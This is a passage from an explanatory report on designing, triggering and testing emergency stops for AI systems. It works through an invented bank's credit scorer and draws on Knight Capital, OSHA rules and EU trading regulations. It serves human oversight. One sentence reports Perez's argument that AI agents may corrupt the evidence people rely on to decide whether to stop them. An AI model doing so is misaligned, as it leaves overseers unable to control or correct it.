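The length of that stage depends on how small a fault the bank wants to find. A tenth of the traffic is 360 applications an hour. If the model normally refuses 20 percent, the bank should expect 72 refusals an hour, give or take about 8 (the standard deviation is √(360 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 7.6). A fault that raised the rate to 30 percent would produce about 108 refusals and be obvious within an hour, but one that raised it to 22 percent would produce about 79, which is within normal hourly variation. To separate 22 from 20 percent by three standard deviations, the bank needs about 3,600 applications, or 10 hours at this stage. Officers could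 find such a fault sooner by reading every refusal, which would mean reading a little over one a minute.

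## How should the documentation say which mechanism to use?

The documentation should say which stop to use, so that a manager facing a faulty system does not have to work it out on the spot. A sensible default is to use the application-level stop first, and the infrastructure-level stop if nobody has confirmed the halt within a set time. The documentation should also list the cases in which staff go straight to the infrastructure-level stop, such as a suspected break-in. *Infrastructure Kill Switch* gives only one condition for using the infrastructure-level stop, an application that is compromised or unresponsive, so a provider has to work out the rest of the rule for its own system.

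### Written conditions in chemical plants

American chemical plants have worked under a similar requirement since the 1990s. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a regulation from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. Paragraph (f) requires the employer to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators. The eCFR's *Operating procedures*, the online text of a separate federal rule, has the same wording.

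The conditions depend on safe upper and lower limits for values such as temperature and pressure, which the employer must record beforehand. The employer must also evaluate what happens outside those limits and give operators the steps for correcting a deviation. An operator can then compare a reading with a limit instead of judging how serious it looks. The employer must keep the procedures where workers can easily reach them, certify every year that they are current, and train operators in emergency shutdown, with a refresher at least every three years.

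OSHA leaves the choice of conditions to the employer, and an AI provider would likewise have to choose its own. The same format would still work well for AI systems, because an entry that names a measurable condition and the person who must act on it gives a manager most of the information they will need under pressure.

Staff also have to recognise the condition when it occurs. Perez cites a leak of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. High-pressure alarms had gone off, but the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The documentation should therefore give the required action beside each alarm, so that staff don't first have to agree on the cause.

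### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no such rule for the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 a fault in that software cost the company more than 460 million dollars. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

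The fault came from a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the company's eight order servers and missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling because it could not detect that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares.

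Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the software stayed connected while the technology team looked for the cause. The team in effect tried a rollback before a stop, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This is a regulator's judgement about one company, and Knight lacked other safeguards too. A second person checking the update could have caught the error. Knight's systems also sent 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Even so, any provider can require in writing that staff stop the system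 before they look for the cause. Knight's staff made the mistake of looking for the cause first, and if the loss built up evenly, each minute of searching cost about 10 million dollars.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends most on whether the application still responds and whether staff can trust its responses. When both are true, the application-level stop has clear advantages because it finishes work in progress, notifies other programs that scoring has stopped, and is easy to reverse. If the review screen doesn't load, pressing the button again only wastes time. If an intruder may control the service, staff can't rely on a "suspended" notice and should go straight to the infrastructure-level stop.

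The further the harm can spread, the more systems staff have to stop. At the invented bank, wrong scores pass into the letter and credit card programs, and neither of the scorer's two stops affects those programs, so the rule has to name their controls too. An AI agent with tools can spread harm further, so the rule may require engineers to cut off the model, the network and the agent's working environment together.

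The faster a system does harm, the less time staff can wait to see whether the first stop has worked. The bank can wait a minute, but a company whose software makes thousands of trades a second cannot, and should probably use both stops at once.

Abruptly halting the bank's scoring system does little damage, because a loan application without a score waits for an officer. Halting the bank's refinancing agent partway through a task can do harm, so the rule for that agent should give its software time to finish the current step. The rule should reserve the infrastructure-level stop for cases where the agent starts another step after the stop command.

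Finally, the rule works only if someone is available to carry it out. If only a platform engineer can use the infrastructure-level stop, the shutdown has to wait for that engineer, so a procedure that works on a weekday afternoon may fail at three in the morning.

### Counting the people a slow stop affects

A provider can estimate the cost of each route to a halt with a short formula:

outputs exposed = rate × (detection + decision + action + completion)

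The rate is the number of outputs the system produces per second. Detection lasts from the first harmful output until someone notices it, decision until that person decides to stop the system, action until someone gives the command, and completion until the last output. Exposed outputs are those produced during these four stages. Only some are wrong, but the bank has to check them all.

Suppose the bank's model develops a fault at noon, when it is scoring one application a second. The lending manager notices after 300 seconds and needs another 120 to read several refusals and decide to stop the model. The application-level stop takes 30 seconds. The manager takes about 18 of these to reach the button and confirm, and the slowest copy of the model takes the other 12 to read the new setting and finish its work. By then, the faulty model has scored 300 + 120 + 30 = 450 applicants.

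So that the manager knows when to give up on a failed stop, the bank sets a limit of 60 seconds from her decision, with 30 seconds for the stop itself and 30 for watching the decision records. One test request would be poor evidence, because if one of the four copies is still scoring, the request has only a one-in-four chance of reaching it. That copy produces a score every four seconds on average. If applications arrive at random, the chance that it produces nothing for t seconds is e^(−t/4), which is about 8 percent after 10 seconds and 0.06 percent after 30.

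After the 60 seconds, she calls an engineer, who takes 300 seconds to respond. The infrastructure-level stop then takes 45 seconds, 15 to give the command and the 30 that Kubernetes by default allows a program that ignores it. These 45 seconds replace the 30 of the first stop, so the total is 300 + 120 + 60 + 300 + 45 = 825 applicants. If the manager is allowed to use the second stop herself, she does not have to wait 300 seconds for the engineer, and the total falls to 525.

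| Route | Detection | Decision | Waiting | Stop | Applicants exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first stop works | 300 s | 120 s | – | 30 s | 450 |
| The first stop fails, and the manager uses the second | 300 s | 120 s | 60 s | 45 s | 525 |
| The first stop fails, and she called the engineer when she decided to stop | 300 s | 120 s | 300 s | 45 s | 765 |
| The first stop fails, and she calls the engineer after 60 seconds | 300 s | 120 s | 360 s | 45 s | 825 |

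Calling the engineer immediately spares 60 applicants if the first stop fails, and the only downside if it works is an unnecessary phone call. The written rule should therefore put the call first.

On the same figures, a manager who went straight to the infrastructure-level stop would leave 465 applicants exposed to the fault. Starting with the application-level stop exposes 450 if it works and 525 if it fails, or 450 + 75p on average, where p is the chance of failure. On speed alone, the default order is therefore better as long as the application-level stop fails less than one time in five. If only an engineer can use the infrastructure-level stop, going straight to it exposes 765, and the default order is better unless the application-level stop fails more than 84 percent of the time, a rate staff would surely notice.

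All these totals are below the 900 seconds (15 minutes) that the letter program waits before sending each letter, so no wrong refusal has left the bank when scoring ends, even on the slowest route. But stopping the scorer does not stop the letters, and on that route staff have only 75 seconds left to hold them. The manager protects every applicant if she notices the fault within 780 seconds (13 minutes) and holds the letters as soon as she decides to stop.

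The margin disappears at night if the engineer is asleep and takes 30 minutes to respond. The total then rises to 2,325 applicants, and if nobody holds the letters, 1,425 people will have received a decision from the faulty model. The nightly re-scoring of existing customers is worse. It processes ten customers a second, so even the quickest route, which takes 450 seconds, exposes 4,500 of them. Holding letters doesn't protect these customers, because the credit card program can use their new scores immediately.

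### From a vague instruction to a usable one

Documentation often contains instructions such as "In the event of a serious malfunction, authorised staff should stop the system without delay by the most appropriate means." A manager could not act on this because she would not know what counts as serious, whether she is authorised, which means is appropriate, or what to do if it fails.

A usable version for the bank would be: "If 100 or more of the last 300 decisions are refusals, the lending manager on duty holds the letters, presses 'Stop scoring' and calls the platform engineer. If the decision records show a new score 60 seconds later, the manager presses 'Shut down service'."

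The limit of 100 is based on the bank's normal refusal rate of 20 percent, or about 60 refusals in 300 decisions. If a fault makes the model refuse half of all applicants, each new decision adds 0.3 refusals to the expected count, which reaches 100 after about 133 applications. If the model refuses everyone, the count reaches 100 after 50 applications. A normally working model would reach the limit by chance roughly once in ten years. A limit of 90 would catch faults a little sooner but produce about 30 false alarms a year. These estimates assume that applicants are independent, which is not quite true, so the bank should check the limit against its own past records.

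No such count would catch a fault that raised refusals only from 20 to 22 percent. For slow faults the bank needs another trigger, such as the number of refusals that officers reverse each hour. The thresholds in the table below are examples, and each provider would have to derive its own.

| What staff or monitoring observe | What to do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| An officer finds one wrong refusal | Reverse it and leave the system running | Loan officer |
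| 100 or more of the last 300 decisions are refusals, or officers reverse five refusals in an hour | Hold the letters, use the application-level stop, call the engineer | Manager on duty |
| A new score appears 60 seconds after the manager decided to stop | Use the infrastructure-level stop | Manager on duty |
| The review screen does not load, or the stop button returns an error | Hold the letters and use the infrastructure-level stop immediately | Manager on duty |
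| The records show a model version that nobody approved, or an unknown account has changed the on/off setting | Cut the scorer's network connections and keep its copies for inspection, then hold the letters | Engineer, or the manager with the infrastructure-level stop if no engineer answers |
| The cloud platform rejects commands | Block traffic to the scorer from outside the affected region | Engineer |
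| More than 100 of the last 1,000 customers in the nightly job drop a risk class | Stop the job and keep the credit card program from using the night's scores | Automatic trigger |
| Something else looks seriously wrong | Hold the letters and use the application-level stop | Manager on duty |

Each trigger is something that a person can see or a program can count. The counts should come from the bank's decision records, not the scoring service's own reports, because a faulty or compromised service may wrongly report normal operation. Perez goes further, arguing that AI agents may themselves corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop them.

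The last row is there because a precise list can discourage a manager from stopping the system early. If the documentation gives a limit of 100 refusals, a manager who sees 80 strange ones may feel obliged to wait. Her instructions should say that she must stop the system when a listed trigger occurs, and that she may stop it earlier if she believes it is causing harm.

The limit also has to appear on the screen that staff monitor. Knight's main monitoring screen did not show the limits for its accounts, so staff had to memorize them, and the screen's figures were delayed in busy periods. The bank's screen could show "Refusals in the last 300 decisions: 112. Limit: 100" beside the stop button.

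If a software company supplies the scorer, it should put the triggers in the instructions for use. Perez explains that Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Perez objects that this leaves the trigger to the deployer's judgement, when the deployer has no independent means of finding such risks and relies on the provider's instructions. The bank can partly remedy this by setting its own triggers, such as the number of refusals, which it can count without inspecting the model.

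### Who may stop the system

In the example, the bank has a strong reason to let the manager use both stops, because reserving the second for engineers exposes another 300 applicants each time the first one fails. Restricting access would guard against a mistaken or malicious shutdown of the infrastructure, which does more damage, but that damage depends mostly on what the control can do. If the manager's button can only set the scoring service to zero copies, as described earlier, she cannot take down anything else with it.

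Public transport authorities have had the same argument about escalators. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider died with clothing caught in an escalator. London leaves its emergency controls open to everyone and fines people who use them without reasonable cause. Misuse continues, and one rail operator counted 219 deliberate activations in a year. The bank has an easier problem because staff log in and the system records who pressed the button.

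A bank can also give staff different levels of shutdown authority. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The bank could let any loan officer hold the letters, which does little harm because scoring continues and no queue builds up, and leave the decision to stop the scorer to the manager. The rule should also let the officer press the button if the manager doesn't answer within a minute.

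The draft European standard on human oversight may eventually require providers to consider staffing. Its table of contents, published by DIN, has headings for "overload and conflict" and for reviewing who holds oversight roles. At the bank, one manager watching several systems could easily take longer than the 300 seconds the example assumes for detection.

People with the authority to stop a system may still hesitate because they fear the consequences. Standard Intelligence recommends that an organisation's policy explicitly protect anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. It argues that staff who see colleagues disciplined for false alarms will wait in ambiguous cases, which are the cases the stop is meant for.

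A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the manager suspects that the model is refusing 50 percent of applicants instead of 20, and that checking will take half an hour, while the letters go out as usual. If she leaves the system on and the fault is real, 540 of the 1,800 applicants in that time will receive a wrong refusal. If she turns it off, she delays all 1,800, whether or not the fault exists. If the bank considers one wrong refusal as bad as 50 delays, the 540 refusals are as bad as 27,000 delays, and stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is higher than 1,800 in 27,000, or one in fifteen. A manager would therefore be right to stop the system when the chance is just above that level, even though she would find no fault about fourteen times out of fifteen.

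The bank should still examine each false alarm, because a trigger that often misleads people needs adjusting. A policy that protects the manager also does little if a stop lowers her bonus, so the bank could leave the stopped hours out of her targets.

The documentation is also unfair to the manager if it makes her responsible for stopping the scorer but gives her only a button that may not work. Perez borrows the phrase "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for an automated system without being able to control it.

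The manager should not have to spend time informing people. Standard Intelligence suggests that the stop trigger alerts to the engineers on duty and the AI governance lead. It should also alert the data protection contact if it affects personal data, and senior management if it threatens business continuity. Incident management software can send these alerts automatically while the manager watches the decision records.

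### Stops that nobody uses

Clear rules matter only if people act on them, and Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how often they don't. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the other 1,400, judging whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

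Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents (80 percent). In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it with an existing switch or legal power, but nobody did. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the technology was missing or nobody had the authority to require its use.

In about 80 percent of the incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 percent they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was a modest 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. He notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He resolved the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided those involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases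 on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

The figure of 972 is therefore more reliable than the figure of 340, which depends on the feasibility question and on a distinction between "available" and "possible" that Perez admits is hard to draw. Both figures probably overstate the problem, since successful stops seldom reach the database. The study also doesn't establish why nobody used the 340 available stops. Some people may have lacked instructions, and others may not have noticed the harm or may have preferred to keep the system running.

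Evidence from aviation suggests that instructions may not be enough. Pilots have a clear rule to abandon a landing and go around if their approach becomes unstable, and they have the authority and the means to follow it. Yet according to a study that Perez cites, they go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

Reminders may help, judging by the escalator near Boston described earlier. After the fatal accident in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but practice and reminders take little effort.

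### Automatic triggers

Software can trigger a stop when people are too slow or unlikely to act. Perez notes that people's attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. That fits a lending manager watching a scorer that works on most days.

Knight could have limited its loss this way. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If they had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second, before anyone could have read a screen. Knight already had automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

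An automatic trigger is necessary when harm becomes irreversible before people can detect it, decide and act. The bank's letter hold usually gives the manager enough time during the day. The nightly job has no such hold and nobody on duty, so it needs its own automatic trigger.

Automation would still reduce the number of new applicants exposed. If the model refuses half of all applicants, refusals reach 100 after about 133 seconds, and the application-level stop takes effect within another 12 seconds. The fault would expose about 145 people instead of 450. If that stop failed, a separate program could watch the decision records for 30 seconds and then trigger the infrastructure-level stop, bringing the total to about 220 people. That program should run outside the scoring service, because the same fault might otherwise disable both.

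The main objection to this trigger is that it can raise false alarms. Refusals may rise for good reasons, for example after an advertising campaign that attracts many people with unpaid debts. An attacker could also set off the trigger by sending applications that the model is bound to refuse. One such application every five seconds, on top of the genuine ones, would raise the refusal rate to a third and halt the bank's lending.

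The bank can reduce this risk by having the software hold the letters, the less disruptive action, when the count reaches 100. The software also alerts the manager, who then decides whether to stop the scorer. A false alarm delays some letters, and a real fault does no irreversible harm to new applicants while she decides. Perez proposes a similar legal rule, a compulsory interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect, only for actions whose potential harm justifies the delay. When nobody is on duty, the software should both hold the letters and stop the scorer. In either case the manager keeps her own stop button, because Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system.

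The bank also has to decide who may change the limits. After several false alarms, staff will be tempted to raise the limit from 100 to 150, and a fault that makes the model refuse 40 percent of applicants would then be unlikely to trigger anything. The bank should require two people to approve such a change and record the reason, as it does for a restart.

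## How can a provider show that both stops work and do not fail together?

A provider can show that each stop works by using it regularly and timing it. It is harder to show that the two stops will rarely fail together, because a joint failure should be so rare that no practical number of drills would reveal it. The provider therefore has to find out what the two stops share, then check that at least one still works when the shared part breaks.

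### Five tests

Standard Intelligence recommends a simulated exercise at least once a year. During a maintenance window, the team activates the emergency stop and checks that processing halts within the declared time, that everyone on the notification list receives the alert, and that the documented restart works. This is a reasonable minimum, but a system is easiest to stop during a maintenance window, when traffic is usually low, the engineers are already logged in, and nobody has to notice a fault first. Five separate tests would cover more than this single exercise.

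The simplest way is to activate each stop and time it from the command to the last new score in the decision records. The hypothetical bank allows 15 seconds for its application-level stop and 30 for Kubernetes to end a program that ignores the shutdown signal. A single run can miss a fault. Suppose someone has mistakenly set the scorer's four copies to re-read the on/off setting every 20 seconds instead of every 10. A copy could then take up to 22 seconds to stop, including two to finish its work. But all four would still stop within 15 seconds in about 18 percent of runs, or (13/20)⁴. Three runs at random moments would all pass only about 0.6 percent of the time.

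The timed test also measures only a small part of the time needed to stop the system. In the earlier example, the manager spent 420 of the 450 seconds noticing the fault and deciding to act. To measure that part, the bank can add fake refusals to the figures on her screen during an ordinary shift, without telling her, and time how long she takes to respond.

The infrastructure-level stop is mainly for a program that no longer responds to commands, so the bank has to test it on one. Engineers can build a test version of the scoring service that ignores both the on/off setting and the shutdown signal but keeps scoring invented applicants. They press the stop button, confirm that scoring continues, and then shut the service down from outside. Freezing the program would be a weaker test because a frozen program produces no scores anyway, so the shutdown would seem to work even if it did nothing.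 The test covers only the failures the engineers built in, and it runs in a test environment, where permissions may differ from those on the live system.

Next, the bank should check that automation does not restart the service. Much of this software reacts only to events, so while the service is stopped for an hour, engineers should add applications to the queue and save an unrelated change to the configuration. After an application-level stop, they should also crash one copy and see whether its replacement starts scoring. At least one test has to run past midnight, when the nightly re-scoring job starts. A good result applies only to the present settings, which a platform upgrade could change.

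An out-of-hours call-out tests people and telephones. Someone rings the engineer on duty at three in the morning and measures the time until the engineer has logged in and could give the stop command. The timing includes login because an expired password can cause a longer delay than waking up. Each call tests one engineer, so with six on the rota and one call a month, the bank needs half a year to test them all. It should base its plans on the slowest response.

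Staff should also rehearse the restart, partly because a manager who has never seen the service come back may hesitate to stop it. They follow the documented order, and also try to restart with only one of the two required approvals to confirm that the system blocks it. After a planned stop the model is healthy and the queue is short, so a rehearsal is poor evidence of how well staff would judge whether a real fault has gone.

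### What a small number of drills can show

If a stop fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent drills in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, four passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent, because a stop with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all four. A stop that fails half the time would still pass all four one time in sixteen.

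| Successes in a row | How long it takes | Failure rates excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A year of quarterly drills | Above 53% |
| 12 | A year of monthly drills | Above 22% |
| 52 | A year of weekly tests | Above 5.6% |
| 149 | Five months of nightly tests | Above 2% (1 in 50) |
| 299 | Ten months of nightly tests | Above 1% (1 in 100) |

Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 50 takes 149 tests without a failure, or 236 if one test fails. With annual exercises alone, even the 149 tests would take about 150 years. The bank therefore needs frequent automated tests of the mechanism and occasional full exercises for everything around it.

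A nightly test of the application-level stop on the live service causes little disruption. A one-minute stop makes 60 applicants wait, and the service can score two a second, so it clears that queue in another minute. The program that runs the test must be able to restart scoring without the usual two approvals, which creates a new risk. The bank should let the program reverse only its own stops, within a few minutes, and never while a real stop is in force.

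These figures assume that every test resembles a real emergency and is independent of the others. The second assumption often fails for software, because the same code usually gives the same result under the same conditions. The bank may learn little more from 149 identical tests at 4 a.m. than from one. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, had used their kill switch successfully several times before it caused an outage the first time they applied it to a particular type of rule. The nightly test should therefore vary the load, the number of copies and the moment the command is sent, and use each narrower stop in turn.

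A workable schedule for the bank might look like this, though the frequencies are a matter of judgement.

| Test | How often | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Timed application-level stop | Nightly | Live service, for one minute |
| Timed infrastructure-level stop | Nightly, and monthly on the live service | Mostly the test environment |
| Infrastructure-level stop on a hung program | Quarterly and before each release | Test environment |
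| Check that automation does not restart the service | Monthly | Test environment with the live settings |
| Out-of-hours call-out | Monthly | The real rota |
| Full exercise with invented refusals and a restart | Twice a year | Live service |

An hour-long automation check on the live service would leave 3,600 applicants waiting, so the bank would run it in a test environment. That environment has to use the same automation settings as the live service, and someone has to compare the two regularly.

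### When one fault disables both stops

Suppose the bank's application-level stop fails on 1 in 50 attempts and its infrastructure-level stop on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both stops fail together on 1 in 5,000 attempts (0.02 × 0.01). The real rate is probably higher, because a single fault can disable both stops at once.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when both stops fail together for the same reason. In *Common Cause Failures*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. If the bank's login server crashes and disables both stops, the crash is the root cause and their shared login is the coupling factor.

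The usual way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. It comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, and IEC 61508, the field's main international standard, favours it. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the others. For two stops with failure rates q₁ and q₂, where q₂ is the smaller:

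chance that both fail = β × q₂ + (1 − β)q₁ × (1 − β)q₂

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of the rarer failures are shared, the probability that both stops fail is 0.001 + (0.018 × 0.009) = 0.00116, or about 1 in 860. Shared faults account for 86 percent of that probability, which is almost six times the estimate that assumes independence.

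| Share of the rarer failures that both stops have in common | Both stops fail on about |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 attempts |
| 1% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 860 |
| 20% | 1 in 470 |

The table also helps the bank decide where to focus its effort. If engineers halve the failure rate of the application-level stop and leave beta at 10 percent, the joint failure rate improves only from 1 in 860 to about 1 in 925. If they halve beta instead, it improves to 1 in 1,500. Once both stops work reasonably well, separating them further reduces the joint failure rate more than perfecting either one.

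Engineers designed the model behind this calculation for identical components, but the two stops are deliberately different. This example applies beta to the rarer failure rate because shared failures cannot outnumber all the failures of either stop. The formula reduces both rates by a tenth to get the independent failures. Strictly, it should subtract only the shared 0.001 from the first rate, but this changes the answer by less than 1 percent. Rausand criticises the model for holding the total failure rate constant, which makes reducing shared failures appear to increase independent ones. The most doubtful assumption is that the rates stay the same in an emergency. A large cloud outage, for example, could make both stops less reliable when the bank needs them.

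The value of beta is also uncertain. According to Rausand, IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, design differences, and staff training. The answers give a beta between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that process signals, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It suggested a beta of 12 percent for shutdown valves and 20 percent for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 percent for both. It concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The results varied widely, and some installations had no shared failures for certain equipment.

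None of these values transfers directly to software, for which field data on shared failures are scarce. The bank's two stops work in different ways, which should lower beta, but the same people operate both, which should raise it. The bank should treat the 10 percent as an illustration. It cannot realistically measure the joint rate, because supporting a claim of 1 in 860 would take about 2,600 paired tests without a joint failure, or seven years of nightly tests.

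### Finding what the two stops share

Hauge and colleagues describe a shutdown during a fire in which several emergency valves closed too slowly. Investigators found that all of the valves took their power from one hydraulic unit, which a crew had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. The event had at first looked like a common-cause failure of the valves themselves. Hauge and colleagues recommend treating a shared component like this as a separate source of failure in the calculation instead of including it in the beta factor.

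The same approach works for the bank. If both stops need the same login service, and that service is down on 1 in 500 attempts, both stops will fail together at least that often, however reliable their other parts are. A provider that knows about this dependency can remove it, or at least include it in its estimate of how often both stops fail.

According to Rausand, looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. The provider can list everything each stop needs, from the manager's screen to the last container, and mark whatever appears on both lists. Engineers then deliberately break each shared item in the test environment and try both stops.

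| What the stops may share | How one fault disables both | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An outage locks out the manager and the engineer | Switch off the sign-on service and try both stops |
| Network | Both commands travel over the same office connection | Disconnect the office and try the second stop over a mobile connection |
| Staff | One person holds both controls and is ill or asleep | Run an exercise without the usual manager |
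| Cloud account | The cloud company locks the account that holds the scorer, the on/off setting and the shutdown program | Block the account's users and try to cut the traffic from outside |
| Decision records | Nobody can see that the first stop failed, so nobody uses the second | Switch off the records screen and see what staff do |
| Maintenance | Someone replaces every key on the same afternoon and makes the same mistake twice | Change one stop and test it before changing the other |

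The row on decision records is easy to overlook because the records are not part of either stop, but the manager uses them to see whether the first stop has failed. If the screen freezes, no new scores will appear and she will believe scoring has ended. The bank's written rule should tell her to treat missing records as a failed stop.

The two stops will still share some dependencies. The bank may have only one lending manager working on a Sunday, or use only one cloud company. For each shared dependency, it should record why it accepts the risk and what staff would do if that dependency failed.

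### The trading rules

EU rules already require tests of this kind from investment firms that trade by algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied since 3 January 2018. Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which is the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one of them without stopping the rest.

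Several articles deal with testing:

- Article 14 requires a policy for using the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or system, and other ways to manage outstanding orders. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and it must review and test these arrangements every year.
- Article 16 requires periodic tests of contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time.
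- Article 9 requires an annual self-assessment and a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies.
- Article 10 requires stress tests as part of that assessment. The firm must show that its controls, including the kill functionality, withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests must not affect the live system.

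The stress test is worth copying because it can reveal delays that a test at normal load would miss. Suppose the bank's busiest period brought 1.5 applications a second, so it tests at three. The scoring service can handle only two a second, so after a minute 60 applications are waiting inside it. If the application-level stop finishes everything the service has already accepted, scoring continues for another 30 seconds, twice the bank's limit. The bank can fix this by finishing only the applications already being scored and sending the waiting ones to the officers' queue.

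The trading rules are weaker on other points because they do not define "immediately" in seconds or require a minimum number of successful tests. A firm that passed one test a year from 2018 to 2026 would have nine successes, which rule out only failure rates above 28 percent.

They don't require a second kill function either. The nearest equivalent is in Articles 20 and 21, which require a firm that lets clients send orders through its systems to be able to stop those orders, using controls separate from the client's own. Two organisations can therefore each halt the same trading, much as a software company and its client bank might each be able to halt a scorer.

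These rules do not bind credit scorers. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, notes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. In the same non-binding briefing, ESMA advises that a firm should be able to suspend outsourced trading without the supplier's consent or intervention. This would also suit a bank that buys its credit scorer, and the bank can test it by stopping the purchased system without help from the supplier's staff.

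Annual self-assessment has limits as evidence. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms under the UK version of the regulation. The quality of self-assessments had improved since 2018, but some firms had omitted whole elements, such as outsourcing, and some had out-of-date policies. Some firms paid external auditors to review their assessments, which often led to recommendations that the firms then tracked. Ten firms are too few to show how common these faults are, but a provider should expect an assessment written entirely by its own staff to have gaps.

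### Which changes require a new test

A successful test is evidence about the system as it was on that day. Article 5 of the European Commission's trading regulation requires further testing after substantial changes, and requires firms to record each material change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. ESMA lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including new decision rules, changes to alert triggers or to the logic of the kill switch, a new outside supplier or data feed, different access arrangements, and retraining of a machine-learning component.

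For the bank, the list might look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the scoring software | Both timed stops, and the shutdown of a hung program |
| Retrained model in the same software | The triggers, using past applications |
| New flag supplier or polling interval | The application-level stop, and what copies do when they lose contact |
| Platform upgrade or new automation | The infrastructure-level stop, and the check for restarts |
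| New login system or network | Both stops, with the shared parts switched off |
| New program that reads the scores | The whole safe state, including stored scores |
| New rota or telephone system | The out-of-hours call-out |
| Marked growth in applications | Both stops at twice the new peak |

Retraining can affect how well the stops work even though it doesn't change them. The bank's limit of 100 refusals in 300 decisions assumes a normal refusal rate of 20 percent. If a retrained model correctly refuses 25 percent, the limit is about three standard deviations above normal instead of nearly six, and false alarms become more frequent.

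ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations may amount to a material change that nobody has tested, so the bank needs to test on a fixed schedule as well as after listed triggers. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented what counts as a material change, while others had a process for catching changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. The bank could catch such errors by having someone outside the development team review a sample of "minor" changes each quarter.

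Frequent releases weaken the statistical evidence. If the bank changes its scoring software every month and tests the stop every night, it collects only about 30 successes per version, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 50 for each version, it can run 149 tests before the release. At three minutes each, these take about seven and a half hours and fit into one night in the test environment. The bank can reasonably give some weight to results from earlier versions if the code that carries out the stop has not changed, but it should disclose this.

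European standards may eventually set such triggers for AI systems. *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, describes monitoring whether risk controls remain effective throughout a system's life and has a clause on verifying them. *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft on cybersecurity, has a clause headed "Life cycle triggers" in its chapter on testing. Both drafts went out for comment in 2026, and the published text may differ. Until a standard sets these triggers, each provider has to write its own list of changes.

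## What should the technical file say about emergency stops?

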